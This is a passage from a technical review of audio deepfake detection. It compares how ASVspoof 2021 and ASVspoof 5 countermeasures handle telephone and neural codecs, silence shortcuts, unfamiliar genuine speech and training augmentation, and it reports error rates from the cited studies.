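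The loss of high frequencies can't fully explain the narrowband results; part of the damage must come from what the telephone system does to the frequencies it keeps. The two simplest baselines, CQCC-GMM and LFCC-GMM, ignore everything above 4,000 hertz, the most that a narrowband line can carry, so losing those frequencies should not affect them. *UR Channel-Robust Synthetic Speech Detection System for ASVspoof 2021* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of all four baselines by condition, and both of these got worse. The EER of LFCC-GMM rose from 12.7% without a codec to 21.2% with A-law and 35.6% on the public telephone network, while that of CQCC-GMM rose from 10.6% to 14.8% and 20.6%.

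### Robust or badly degraded?

Researchers disagree about what this test shows. Delgado and colleagues conclude that countermeasures are "robust to newly introduced encoding and transmission effects", while others use the same recordings to show how badly countermeasures fail when the channel changes. Most of the disagreement comes from grouping together systems that developers had prepared for telephone speech and systems trained only on clean speech.

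The organisers' conclusion is about entries from teams that knew to expect telephone speech. The five best entries all used augmentation, adding transformed copies of the recordings to their training data. The winner made these copies with telephone codecs, while others used noise, room echo, media codecs or changes of speed.

In the supplement to the same paper, Delgado and colleagues report training eight versions of a baseline-level network on clean speech alone, varying the input features, the last layers and the training objective. Their EERs were between 2.6% and 6.2% on the 2019 test set, and between 12.1% and 30.0% on the 2021 telephone recordings.

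*Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors* (Jung, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a system that finds the fake passages within a partly fake recording and groups them by the method that produced them. It builds on WavLM, a large model that learned general features of speech from a great deal of unlabelled audio. The researchers trained the system on spliced recordings made from the clean 2019 data, without augmentation, and ran it on the 2021 telephone recordings as an ordinary detector. The table compares it with the best baseline, B03, and with the entry by Chen and colleagues, who used augmentation.

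| EER by condition | B03, no augmentation | Chen and colleagues, augmentation | Jung and colleagues, no augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codec | 6.71% | 4.73% | 3.97% |
| G.722 (wideband) | 6.34% | 5.06% | 5.74% |
| Opus (wideband) | 6.66% | 5.82% | 26.18% |
| A-law (narrowband) | 8.89% | 4.47% | 14.64% |
| µ-law (narrowband) | 9.25% | 4.71% | 15.04% |
| GSM (narrowband) | 11.00% | 5.18% | 41.85% |
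| Public telephone network (narrowband) | 12.02% | 6.20% | 32.45% |
| All conditions pooled | 9.26% | 5.46% | 25.29% |

The system with the lowest error on clean speech has by far the highest error over GSM, where it does little better than chance. Its errors depend on compression as well as bandwidth. G.722 and Opus both keep 16,000 samples per second, but Opus used about a quarter of G.722's bit rate here, and the system's EER was more than four times as high with Opus. Its scores also seem to have shifted between conditions, since its EER averages 20.0% when each of the seven conditions has its own threshold but is 25.3% when all seven share one. For the other two systems, the EER with a shared threshold is within 0.6 points of the average.

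The GSM figure is a weak basis for predicting how other modern detectors would perform. It is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 10.2 points, so the size of the failure varied a lot even between copies of the same system. Jung and colleagues also built the system for a different task. It rates a recording by its most suspicious 20 milliseconds, so a codec that makes one brief moment of genuine speech sound odd could cause a false alarm. A detector that averages over the whole recording might raise fewer false alarms.

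Large pretrained models can also work well over telephone lines. Delgado and colleagues list a 2022 system by Hemlata Tak and colleagues that combined a similar model, wav2vec 2.0, with augmentation. Its EER on the telephone task was 0.82%, lower than the winner's, although the challenge rules would have excluded it because the underlying model had learned from outside speech. This system and the one by Jung and colleagues differ in too many ways to credit the whole gap between them to augmentation, but pretraining on a lot of speech was clearly not enough to protect the latter.

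Telephone transmission hardly affected the entry by Chen and colleagues. Its EER was no higher with A-law and µ-law than without a codec. The team had processed its training data with simulated landline, mobile and internet codecs, including µ-law and GSM, two of the three codecs that the organisers withheld. The system's EER was highest for Opus and the public telephone network, the two conditions whose codecs the training could not have fully covered, though the differences are only about a percentage point.

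This entry combines seven networks of mostly newer design, so comparing it with B03 does not isolate the effect of augmentation. The organisers ran a controlled comparison, adding noise, echo or MP3 compression to the training of a single network, and the best result was a drop from 12.1% to 11.5%. The cleanest evidence is still from Zhang and colleagues, who trained the same network with and without filtered copies. Adding the copies improved performance on unfamiliar devices from near chance to EERs of about 4%, but the study changed the devices and not the codecs.

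B03 does not fit either group well. It had no augmentation, but its EER on the worst line was less than double its EER on clean speech. Its input may explain this. Delgado and colleagues describe its features as similar to those of LFCC-GMM, which ignores frequencies above 4,000 hertz. If B03 ignores them too, that would have reduced its accuracy on clean speech but limited how much accuracy it lost on a narrowband line.

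The best-prepared entries can thus fairly be called robust against the average attack, but not against A18 over the public telephone network. Nor were the ten entries that did poorly in the final phase robust, or most countermeasures trained only on clean speech.

### What the design leaves out

The telephone task changed very little besides the channel, which makes the comparison between conditions trustworthy but the test easier than real use. It reused the 13 attacks from the 2019 test set. Teams could not train on these attacks, but results on them had been public for two years, so anyone could choose a type of network known to do well against them. The test also left out the newer speech generators that existed by 2021.

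All the speech also came from the VCTK corpus, so a countermeasure could still rely on any quirks of that corpus that survived the codec. In the challenge's separate deepfake task, which included recordings from other corpora, the best EER was 15.64%. The organisers added no background noise to the telephone recordings, although people often make calls from streets and cars. Both limitations probably make the absolute error rates too low. It is less clear whether they also distort the differences between codecs, since noise could hide the same faint artefacts that a codec removes.

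The choice of threshold is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know how a deployed monitor would behave. Delgado and colleagues define the cost of a countermeasure at a threshold τ as

t-DCF(τ) = C₀ + C₁ · (share of genuine speech rejected at τ) + C₂ · (share of fakes accepted at τ)

The three constants combine the speaker verifier's errors with assumptions about the application, such as that 5% of attempts are spoofed and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as turning away the right customer. The organisers divide the result by the cost of having no useful countermeasure, so a useless system scores 1. They report only the cost at the best τ. Finding that τ, like finding the equal-error threshold, requires the correct labels.

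Because the main results use one threshold for all seven conditions, a system's error rate rises if its scores for GSM calls are out of line with its scores for clean speech. But that threshold was chosen afterwards as the best one for this particular mixture. If a bank set its threshold on clean recordings and then opened a telephone service, its errors on the first day would depend on where telephone speech scored relative to that threshold, which the challenge did not measure. The figures for the telephone task could also hide an imbalance like the one Zhou and Wang found, in which most genuine speech was rejected despite a moderate EER. They are error rates for whole conditions, so they do not show what share of recordings received a different verdict after passing through the telephone.

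## Diagnostic subsets: silence and recording source as hidden cues

The telephone task changed the phone line but kept the same corpus. ASVspoof 2021 also had a deepfake task, on fake speech posted online, which changed the compression and the source of the recordings at once. Most systems did well in the practice phase but all did badly in the final test, and compression explained very little of the gap.

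The organisers, Delgado and colleagues, left some recordings uncompressed and compressed others with MP3, M4A or Ogg Vorbis, each at a lower and a higher bit rate. Two further conditions used double compression (MP3 or Ogg, then M4A), as happens when someone downloads a clip from one site and uploads it to another. All nine conditions contain both genuine and fake speech. The scenario has no speaker verifier, so the organisers ranked the systems by EER.

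Some of the speech came from the 2019 test set, which was drawn from VCTK, the same corpus as the training data. The rest came from the Voice Conversion Challenges of 2018 and 2020, whose genuine speech comes from two other corpora and 26 other speakers. Including these contests raised the number of attack algorithms to more than 100. Teams trained and submitted under the same rules as in the telephone task. The practice sample contained only VCTK speech, and the organisers did not name the new sources until the challenge ended.

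The organisers counted 23 of 33 systems with an EER below 10% in the practice phase, though their full results list 26. Every system exceeded 15% in the final phase. The winner, T23, rose from 0.24% to 15.64%. An anonymous team had the best practice score, 0.10%, but finished 22nd with 23.57%. In a first summary of the challenge, from September 2021, Delgado and colleagues had described the deepfake results as close to those of earlier editions.

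### Splitting the final test by source

New sources and new compression conditions both arrived in the final phase, so comparing the two phases can't tell their effects apart. The organisers' later paper at first attributes the gap to the withheld compression conditions. It then recomputes the EER for chosen combinations of genuine and fake speech, with all nine conditions pooled each time. These are the results for the winner, the runner-up (T20) and the best baseline (B04, a network that works directly on the waveform):

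| Genuine speech from | Fakes from | T23 | T20 | B04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | All sources | 15.63% | 16.04% | 22.38% |
| VCTK | VCTK | 0.33% | 2.41% | 6.21% |
| VCTK | 2018 and 2020 contests | 0.60% | 1.98% | 3.09% |
| VCTK | All sources | 0.55% | 2.05% | 3.56% |
| 2018 contest | All sources | 23.39% | 27.64% | 34.44% |
| 2020 contest | All sources | 16.98% | 19.77% | 31.48% |

When the genuine speech comes from VCTK, T23's EER is 0.55% against all the fakes in the test. The errors appear when the genuine speech comes from other sources, because the detectors mistook unfamiliar real speakers for fakes. New attack algorithms were therefore not the problem, and T20 and B04 even detected unfamiliar fakes more accurately than familiar ones.

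The same figures put an upper bound on the effect of compression. For VCTK speech, T23 had an EER of 0.24% in the practice phase and 0.33% with all nine compression conditions. Across the six systems that Delgado and colleagues analysed this way, the difference ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. Double compression was not especially harmful either, since its median errors were lower than those for MP3 or M4A alone.

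The score distributions are consistent with this. Fakes from all three sources got similar scores, while genuine speech from the new sources scored closer to the fakes. A new threshold would not fully fix this, because 23.39% is the error at the best threshold for that combination. The threshold behind T23's 0.55% lets through only 0.55% of the same fakes instead of 23.39%, so it is stricter and would reject even more of the genuine 2018 recordings.

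The organisers made this split after seeing the results, and only for the five best entries and the best baseline. The pattern is so large and consistent across these six that chance is an unlikely explanation, but its size could differ in the weaker entries. The split also doesn't show what about the new recordings misled the detectors, because those recordings differ from VCTK in speakers, microphones, rooms and, for some of the 2020 data, language.

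### Silence at the ends of a recording

They also differ in how much of each recording is silence. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, noticed that genuine recordings in the 2019 data begin and end with longer silences than most of the fakes. Text-to-speech systems usually add no silence at the ends, partly because developers trim it from the training data. The researchers trained a small network on only the length of the silence before the first word. It had an EER of 15.1% on the 2019 test set and 17.4% on the practice sample of the deepfake task.

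To test for this, the challenge organisers had included a hidden subset of recordings from which software had cut pauses, breaths and background hum. Although this transformation is benign, the ten best systems made far more errors on these files. Errors rose more for synthetic speech than for converted speech, which fits the explanation that the systems relied on the length of silences. A voice-conversion system starts from a real recording and keeps its long silences, so their length was already of little use for detecting converted speech.

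In the deepfake task, the hidden files all came from the 2019 data, so new speakers or microphones can't explain the extra errors. To find out which silences mattered, Delgado and colleagues later cut different parts separately and ran their baselines again. These are the EERs of two of them on that part of the deepfake task:

| Non-speech removed | B03 | B04 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.22% | 6.22% |
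| Between words | 11.16% | 4.85% |
| At both ends | 34.38% | 32.32% |
| All | 34.54% | 34.65% |

Removing the pauses between words made the task slightly easier, but removing the silence at the ends did almost as much harm as removing all the silence.

To test whether silence could also explain the failure on new sources, the organisers used no detector and scored each uncompressed recording by its share of non-speech. This score separated genuine VCTK speech from the fakes of the two conversion contests with an EER of 9.19%. For genuine speech from the 2018 and 2020 contests, against all fakes, the EERs were 44.17% and 51.14%, close to chance. The score also separated genuine VCTK speech from genuine 2018 speech with an EER of 11.90%. In this data, then, long silence is mostly a sign that a recording comes from VCTK.

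A detector that had learned this cue would fail roughly, but not exactly, where the submitted systems failed. The share of silence is a worse cue for the 2020 recordings than for the 2018 ones, but all six systems made more errors on the 2018 ones. Something else must also matter, possibly the voices. The training partition has only 20 speakers, and the organisers suspect that detectors had adapted too closely to them. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal (2026)* makes the related argument that detectors can learn to recognise a synthesiser's characteristic voice instead of more general signs of synthesis.

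### Later tests of the silence explanation

Later studies confirm that detectors trained on the 2019 data use silence, but they also show that silence can explain only some of the detectors' results. In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) scored recordings in the 2019 test set by their share of silence and calculated the EER separately for each attack. It was between 0.2% and 7.9% for each of the ten text-to-speech attacks and between 46% and 47% for the three voice-conversion attacks. This matches the difference between the two attack types that the organisers had proposed.

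The researchers then trained three detectors with and without silence and tested them on the deepfake task. AASIST, the most accurate of the three, had an EER of 3.7% on the practice set and 16.9% on the final set when the recordings kept their silence. When the researchers cut the silence from both the training and test data, the EERs rose to 25.6% and 27.9%. The gap between the two sets almost disappeared, but only because the practice set had become hard as well. Silence therefore explains the low error on the practice set better than the high error on the final set.

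Training AASIST without silence only slightly reduced the errors caused by removing silence from the test recordings. On the 2019 test set, its EER was 1.6% with silence, 23.8% when silence was removed only from the test recordings, and 21.0% when it was removed from the training recordings too. The silences evidently contained information that AASIST couldn't get from the speech, because retraining should have removed most of the errors if the trimmed recordings had merely been unfamiliar.

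Some of that evidence may be legitimate, because real silence contains breaths and small mouth sounds that speech generators reproduce badly. When Zhang and colleagues masked all the speech and kept only the silences, one of their networks still had EERs of 6% to 20% on the voice-conversion attacks, for which the share of silence is useless as a cue. A detector that relies on how long the silence lasts, however, has learned how someone prepared a dataset. Cutting silence out removes both its sound and its length as cues, so the errors in the hidden subset can't all count as evidence of a shortcut.

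Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, tested whether the dependence persists in a large pretrained model. They left the speech model WavLM unchanged and trained a small classifier on the output of each of its 12 layers. They trimmed silence only at the ends of the recordings and tried every combination of trimmed and untrimmed training and test data. These are the EERs for the fourth layer on the 2019 test set:

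| | Tested untrimmed | Tested trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained untrimmed | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Trained trimmed | 5.37% | 5.99% |

The classifier trained on untrimmed speech lost much of its accuracy when silence was trimmed from the test recordings, while the other classifier's accuracy hardly changed. Trimming only the test recordings raised the equal error rate (EER) at every layer, by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points. So pretraining on a large amount of speech did not prevent the classifier from relying on silence.

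On In-the-Wild, the corpus of genuine and fake recordings of public figures, the cue is reversed. The median genuine recording starts with no silence and the median fake with 0.24 seconds, whereas the medians in the 2019 test set are 0.77 seconds for genuine recordings and 0.05 seconds for fakes. A classifier that used only silence had an EER of 18.8% on the 2019 test set and about 50% or worse on In-the-Wild. Most of the failure on In-the-Wild must have other causes, however, because trimming its recordings changed the EER of classifiers trained on untrimmed speech by at most 1.1 points. Trimming the training recordings as well lowered the EER of the fourth layer from 18.3% to 15.1%, but the confidence interval for that improvement includes zero.

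A detector's accuracy can drop because it can no longer use a shortcut it learned, or because the recording has become harder for any detector. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, tell these apart by comparing detectors with different training, since a harder recording should affect all of them and a broken shortcut only those that had learned it. One detector was trained on 2019 data with its silences intact, and another with several kinds of augmentation, including trimmed silence. When the researchers altered the non-speech part of both genuine and fake recordings, the first detector's error cost rose about 64-fold and the second's fell slightly. GSM compression, by contrast, raised both detectors' error costs by similar proportions, 81% and 68%.

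The 64-fold figure exaggerates the rise, because the first detector's error cost started at only 0.004. It reached about 0.26, while the second detector's error cost was about 0.2 before the change and slightly lower after it. Rubio and colleagues also added training data from ASVspoof 5, in which genuine and fake speech differ in silence in the same way. The error cost still rose about 16-fold, so more data of the same kind did not remove the dependence on silence.

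### Simulated and real replay

Another hidden subset tested the use of simulated data. In the replay task, an attacker plays a recording of the victim to a speaker-verification system. Teams trained their detectors on simulated replays from the 2019 challenge, and Delgado and colleagues tested the detectors on recordings made in nine real rooms. For the hidden subset, the organisers simulated these recordings in software, using the measured impulse responses and background noise of the same rooms and microphones.

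Most of the ten best systems did worse on simulated replays than on real recordings, even though they had been trained on simulated replays. Four had a min t-DCF above 0.99 on the simulated replays, making them practically useless there. The ranking also changed. T16, second on the real recordings, went from 0.81 to 1.00, while T04, fifth on the real ones, improved from 0.72 to 0.66, the best result on the simulated ones. The attacker's microphone quality and distance to the victim clearly affected errors in the real rooms, but such factors made less difference in the simulated ones.

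The organisers think the simulation lost traces of real recording and playback that detectors had used. Training may also matter, since three of the five best systems on real recordings had augmented their training data with simulated room acoustics, while the two whose performance collapsed, T16 and T01, had not. Five systems are too few to provide more than a hint. The "real" recordings were also partly artificial, because they used a high-quality loudspeaker in place of a live talker.

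Anyone who tests a monitor on simulated benign transformations therefore needs some real examples to check the simulation against. In the channel experiment on 2019 data, real recording devices might also have produced quite different error rates from the 12 simulated ones.

### Variety in the genuine speech

Designers of such tests have usually made them harder by adding attacks. In the deepfake task, the best system performed well against more than 100 attack algorithms but poorly on genuine speech from two unfamiliar contests. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) tests for this problem by pairing fakes from 164 synthesisers with nine kinds of genuine speech, including audiobooks, meetings and celebrity interviews, and computing a separate EER for every pair.

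Three detectors trained mainly on the 2019 data had an average EER of about 1% when the genuine speech came from VCTK, and between 12% and 22% when it came from interviews. Each average covers the same 164 synthesisers, so the difference must come from the genuine speech, but the cause could be noise, speaking style or recording equipment. Kwok and colleagues also criticise the usual practice of pooling all recordings into one EER, because a small group of recordings then has little influence on the threshold. A detector could reject most interviews and still have a low pooled EER if the test contained few of them.

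Training data may need the same variety. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection*, trained one detector on data with many speech generators but few genuine speakers, and another on data with varied genuine speech but fewer generators. At a fixed threshold on In-the-Wild, the first detector's errors were mostly on genuine speech and the second's were mostly on fakes. Their accuracies were 71% and 75%, and training on both datasets together raised accuracy to 80%. Other differences between the datasets could also explain these results. The first has 16 fakes per genuine recording and the second has about five, which could by itself make the first detector more likely to call speech fake. The combined dataset is also larger than either alone. An experiment that held the size and the proportion of fakes constant would show how much of the improvement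 comes from variety.

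## Later speech tests: crowdsourced recordings and neural codecs

For ASVspoof 5, which ran in 2024, the organisers replaced VCTK with LibriVox, a far more varied source of genuine speech. LibriVox is a collection of free audiobooks that volunteers read at home or in the office with their own equipment. The switch increased the number of speakers from about 100 to almost 2,000. The test set for stand-alone detectors has 138,688 genuine and 542,086 fake recordings, from 737 speakers who do not appear in the training data.

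None of the test's 16 attack algorithms appears in the training or development data, so the attacks were also new to the teams. Nine synthesise or convert speech in the usual way. The other seven are deliberate evasion because they add a step meant to deceive a detector or a speaker verifier, but the pooled results include them.

### Codecs and shortcuts in the new test

In their paper on the database, Wang and colleagues describe 11 ways they processed the test recordings, besides leaving some uncompressed. Six use speech codecs (Opus, AMR and Speex, each at wideband and narrowband rates), two use the media formats MP3 and M4A, and one simulates a telephone call. The other two use Encodec, a neural codec, alone or after MP3. The organisers made all 12 versions of a fifth of the test recordings, which would allow researchers to count how many verdicts flip when only the codec changes, but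 their published results by codec are error costs.

The organisers also edited the development and test sets to remove the silence cue that had spoiled the 2019 data. They trimmed each recording to between 4 and 10 seconds, cut a random part of the silence at each end, and set all recordings to the same peak volume. Volume, silence and length then hardly differed between genuine and fake speech. The organisers left the training set unchanged to encourage methods that ignore such cues. A detector can still learn from silence in training, as Rubio and colleagues found, but this does not help it in the test.

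### Challenge results

The 53 teams could enter under two sets of rules. In the closed condition, they trained only on ASVspoof 5 data. In the open condition, they could add outside data and pretrained models, as long as these contained none of the test speakers or recordings. One baseline, AASIST, was a strong detector on earlier data but had an EER of 29.12% here. Wang and colleagues report a best EER of 8.61% in the closed condition and 2.59% in the open one. Nearly all the leading teams in the open condition used large pretrained speech models.

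The organisers ranked the entries by a detection cost:

cost = 1.9 · (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The factor of 1.9 follows from the same assumptions as in 2021 about how common fakes are and how much worse it is to accept a fake than to reject real speech. A system that accepts everything has a cost of 1. Wang and colleagues found that costs were highest for Encodec, with or without MP3, followed by the narrowband codecs. Among the better half of the open entries, the median cost for Encodec alone was 0.26, not far below the 0.33 for the hardest attack, a publicly available speech generator called YourTTS.

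These are again costs at the best threshold. For the first time in the series, the organisers also calculated the cost at a threshold fixed in advance. The winning open entry's cost rose from 0.075 to 1 at this threshold, because it accepted every recording. The fixed threshold, about −0.64, is meant for log-likelihood ratios, which are positive when a recording is more probable if genuine than if fake, and negative when it is less probable. The winner's scores ran from 0 to 1, so all were above the threshold. At the fixed threshold, 15 of the 34 open entries had a cost of 1 or more.

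The rules encouraged but did not require teams to submit scores on the expected scale, and a simple formula repaired most of the winner's loss. The third-placed entry, which had converted its scores properly, is more informative about deployment. Its cost was 0.094 at the best threshold and 0.138, nearly 50% higher, at the fixed threshold, which was chosen without the test labels. New speakers, attacks and codecs all contributed to the increase.

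### The same entries on older recordings

After the challenge, four of the five best open teams ran their systems on samples from earlier datasets, each with 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings. Wang and colleagues report these EERs:

| Test data | Lowest of the four | Highest of the four |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 26.6% |
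| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.9% | 14.7% |

Detectors trained on similar data handle the clean studio recordings from 2019 easily, so the high errors here must come from unfamiliarity. Training on recordings that hundreds of volunteers made with their own microphones did not prepare these systems for studio speech. The organisers acknowledge that their new source is still narrow, since it consists entirely of English audiobook readings. They also point out an advantage of uniform training data, which gives a detector fewer accidental differences between genuine and fake speech to learn from, and they would put more of the variety into the test.

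### Codecs and attacks in 2026

Results for individual codecs are available for two systems from 2026. In *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning*, Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues (2026) built a detector and a speaker verifier on one pretrained model. They used the challenge's telephone track, which leaves out Encodec, MP3 and M4A. The second system is ARCAS 290M, a commercial detector from Neural Defend. Its developers, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, report an EER of 0.14% on the full test set for stand-alone detectors in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (November 2026).

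| EER by condition | Farhadipour and colleagues | Neural Defend |
|---|---|---|
| No codec | – | 0.05% |
| Opus, wideband | 3.13% | 0.14% |
| AMR, wideband | 2.88% | 0.17% |
| Speex, wideband | 3.19% | 0.04% |
| MP3 | – | 0.03% |
| M4A | – | 0.11% |
| Encodec | – | 0.28% |
| MP3, then Encodec | – | 0.35% |
| Opus, narrowband | 3.49% | 0.29% |
| AMR, narrowband | 3.32% | 0.13% |
| Speex, narrowband | 3.05% | 0.10% |
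| Simulated telephone call | 4.48% | 0.10% |

The first system's EER varies little across six of the seven codec conditions, from 2.88% to 3.49%, and narrowband speech is only slightly harder than wideband. The EER rises to 4.48% on the seventh, which Farhadipour and colleagues call the most compressed condition. But Wang and colleagues, in their database paper, describe it as a simulation of calls from various devices to a call centre, so the higher error may be due more to the devices or the line than to the compression.

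The differences between attacks are much larger, from 0.48% for the generator XTTS to 7.74% for YourTTS. Both are ordinary speech generators, so the range would be the same without the seven evasive attacks. Attacks therefore now affect this system more than codecs do. But the comparison makes codecs look less disruptive, because Farhadipour and colleagues trained the detector on copies processed with all seven codecs, while every attack in the test was new to it. Their test also omits the neural codec, the hardest one in the challenge.

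Neural Defend's result covers Encodec, which raises the system's EER from 0.05% to 0.28%, a large relative increase, though only 0.23 percentage points. Selvarajan and colleagues also report errors at the system's deployed threshold, which the challenge results mostly lack. At that threshold, the system wrongly flagged 219 genuine recordings (0.16%) and missed 302 fakes (0.06%). Of the missed fakes, 169 had gone through Encodec and 146 were made with YourTTS, so the misses are concentrated in conditions that also gave the challenge entries trouble.

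The 0.14% isn't directly comparable with the challenge's best EER of 2.59%, because Neural Defend was not bound by the rule that kept test speakers out of the training data. Since LibriVox is public, a large training set of public speech may include the same readers. However, four other commercial detectors also have low EERs on ASVspoof 5 data, between 0.38% and 0.79%, according to the Speech DF Arena, an academic leaderboard cited by Selvarajan and colleagues.

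### Why genuine audiobooks look fake

Less well-prepared detectors make their errors on genuine speech, as they did in the 2021 deepfake task. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025) describe a model they trained at Intel on 2019 data and an in-house collection. On a sample of the ASVspoof 5 test, it recognised nearly all the fakes, whatever the attack, but its EER was 19.26% because it did badly on genuine recordings. They attribute this to codec compression, which they say was extreme in some cases and was applied only to the genuine recordings.

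That last statement is wrong. The database paper by Wang and colleagues says the organisers processed both genuine and fake speech, and *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) describes the data the same way.

Compression could still explain the errors, because compression traces that make speech sound artificial cause errors only on genuine recordings. But Lopez and colleagues also report that a model trained only on ASVspoof 5's uncompressed training data had an EER of 7.68%, and that adding copies processed with Encodec reduced it only to 7.58%. These results suggest other causes, since training on this kind of recording evidently helped more than training on the codec. An error rate for uncompressed genuine recordings alone would distinguish between the two explanations.

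Training on the in-house collection also seems to have made detection worse. For a model trained on 2019 data with added noise, including the collection raised the EER on the ASVspoof 5 sample from 10.65% to 18.35%. About 90% of the collection was fake speech, which the Intel researchers had made by passing genuine recordings through 28 vocoders, programs that rebuild a waveform from a compact description of the sound. A model that learns to classify such rebuilt speech as fake may well misclassify genuine speech that a codec has rebuilt. The collection also added other speakers and recording conditions, so this experiment can't confirm that explanation.

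### Which label a resynthesised recording should get

A neural codec has an encoder that turns speech into a short sequence of codes, or tokens, and a decoder that rebuilds the sound from them. Many recent speech generators are language models that generate such tokens and use a codec's decoder to turn them into sound. The same decoder can therefore produce both a real person's voice on a compressed call and a fake voice.

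Xiao and colleagues built a test set for this case in February 2026, as an extension of ASVspoof 5. Its fakes come from six generators that work with codec tokens. Its genuine speech is partly unprocessed and partly resynthesised, meaning that a neural codec has encoded and rebuilt it. They trained two kinds of detector, X-AASIST and LWBN, on either ASVspoof 5 or the new set:

| Detector and training data | ASVspoof 5 | New set, genuine speech unprocessed | New set, genuine speech resynthesised | New set, all |
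|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | 9.07% | 33.09% | 45.33% | 43.13% |
| LWBN, ASVspoof 5 | 8.27% | 31.24% | 41.03% | 39.29% |
| X-AASIST, new set | 51.63% | 10.67% | 22.06% | 20.35% |
| LWBN, new set | 68.02% | 10.00% | 20.65% | 19.35% |

The detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 do badly on the new set even when the genuine speech is unprocessed, so unfamiliar generators account for most of the increase in error. Resynthesis adds another 10 to 12 percentage points. Separate detectors trained on the new set, using only 3,600 genuine and 14,400 fake recordings, have lower error there but exceed 50% on ASVspoof 5, so they tend to rank its genuine speech as more fake than the fakes. The small set therefore can't replace ASVspoof 5 as training data, but these results don't show whether adding it to ASVspoof 5 would do any damage.

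The errors by codec show that X-AASIST had learned to treat the traces of particular codecs as signs of a fake. The new training data included fakes from generators that use the decoders of Encodec, Mimi and DAC, and the detector's EERs on genuine speech resynthesised with these codecs were 24.5%, 31.0% and 17.8%. The EER was 10.9% for a fourth codec, XCodec2, which was not used to make any of the training fakes.

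Xiao and colleagues then tried both labels. In each training run they replaced about half of the genuine recordings with versions from one codec, and called those versions either genuine or fake. These are the changes in X-AASIST's EER, in percentage points:

| Codec used in training | Called genuine: resynthesised speech | Called genuine: unprocessed speech | Called fake: resynthesised speech | Called fake: unprocessed speech |
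|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encodec | −7.1 | +0.3 | +5.4 | +1.8 |
| Mimi | −10.8 | −2.0 | +4.9 | +0.8 |
| DAC | −8.7 | −2.8 | +8.5 | +5.3 |
| XCodec2 | −0.3 | +2.0 | −0.7 | +0.6 |

The test always counted resynthesised speech as genuine, so training the detector to call it fake was bound to give poor results on that speech. Unprocessed speech gives a fairer test of the "fake" label, because training with that label might have helped the detector catch more fakes there. It did not lower the EER on unprocessed speech for any of the four codecs.

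The "genuine" label also makes some fakes harder to detect. Labelling resynthesised Mimi speech as genuine raised X-AASIST's EER on fakes from CSM, a generator that uses Mimi's decoder, from 7.5% to about 14%. Doing the same with XCodec2 had a similar effect on fakes from the generator built on it. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend labelling resynthesised speech as genuine if the codec was designed for compression and as fake if it was designed for speech generation. They regard codecs that do both well as an unsolved problem.

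This advice is reasonable for training, but it does not settle which verdict is correct. A bank wants to know whether its customer spoke the words, and a codec's purpose does not affect that. Wang and colleagues apply the same principle in ASVspoof 5, defining fake speech as speech generated by speech synthesis or voice conversion. They expect the definition to need revision, partly because neural noise removal leaves similar traces in genuine speech. Under this definition, neural compression is a benign transformation, and a recording of a real person that a codec has resynthesised should count as genuine in every test. A developer may still label such recordings fake in training if that improves detection, but then has to measure how many real callers the detector rejects.

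A detector that meets this standard can't rely on the decoder's traces, because real and fake speech both carry them. It has to find evidence in the tokens, such as unnatural rhythm or intonation. ASVspoof 5 tests only part of this ability, because it passes speech through Encodec but none of its test attacks generates speech with Encodec's decoder. A bank therefore can't infer from the commercial detectors' low error rates on ASVspoof 5 how they would perform if genuine calls and fakes used the same codec.

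## Training experiments in speech: which repairs held up

A developer can train a detector on every codec in use today, but not on next year's codec or future customers' microphones. A repair is therefore most useful if it also reduces errors on transformations and sources of speech that were absent from training. Researchers have tried five repairs often enough to judge them this way: simulating codecs, adding generic noise, disturbing the phase of the sound, starting from a pretrained speech model, and combining several detectors. The comparisons from 2021 to 2023 are dated, because most of them used small networks that the leading systems have since replaced, but they still separate the effects of the repairs better than most later work.

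### Simulated codecs and channels

In codec augmentation, developers pass training recordings through codec software and keep the labels. Cohen, Rimon and colleagues (2021), in *A Study On Data Augmentation In Voice Anti-Spoofing*, did this in two ways. For the deepfake task of ASVspoof 2021, they compressed recordings as MP3 or M4A at various bit rates and decompressed them again. For the telephone task, they chose a landline, mobile, internet or satellite channel and one of its codecs, varied the volume, filtered the recording to the codec's bandwidth, compressed it and dropped random packets. They trained three networks with and without such copies:

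| Network | Telephone, without | Telephone, with | Deepfake, without | Deepfake, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 40.73% | 5.18% | 46.49% | 17.51% |
| SENet | 38.20% | 6.14% | 40.32% | 19.47% |
| OCS-ResNet | 21.41% | 6.59% | 29.31% | 28.52% |

The gains on the telephone task are large partly because these networks performed so poorly on it without augmentation. Even the best baseline had an equal error rate of 9.26%.

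Most of the telephone codecs had also appeared in training. Cohen and colleagues count A-law and µ-law as new to their detectors, but their training codecs include G.711, the standard that defines both. In a separate, more informative experiment, one of their detectors, trained on MP3 and M4A copies, had an EER of 3.63% on 2019 recordings in those formats, 3.70% on the same recordings in Opus and 3.82% in Ogg Vorbis. The repair therefore also worked on new codecs, at least those that, like MP3 and M4A, discard sounds people can hardly hear.

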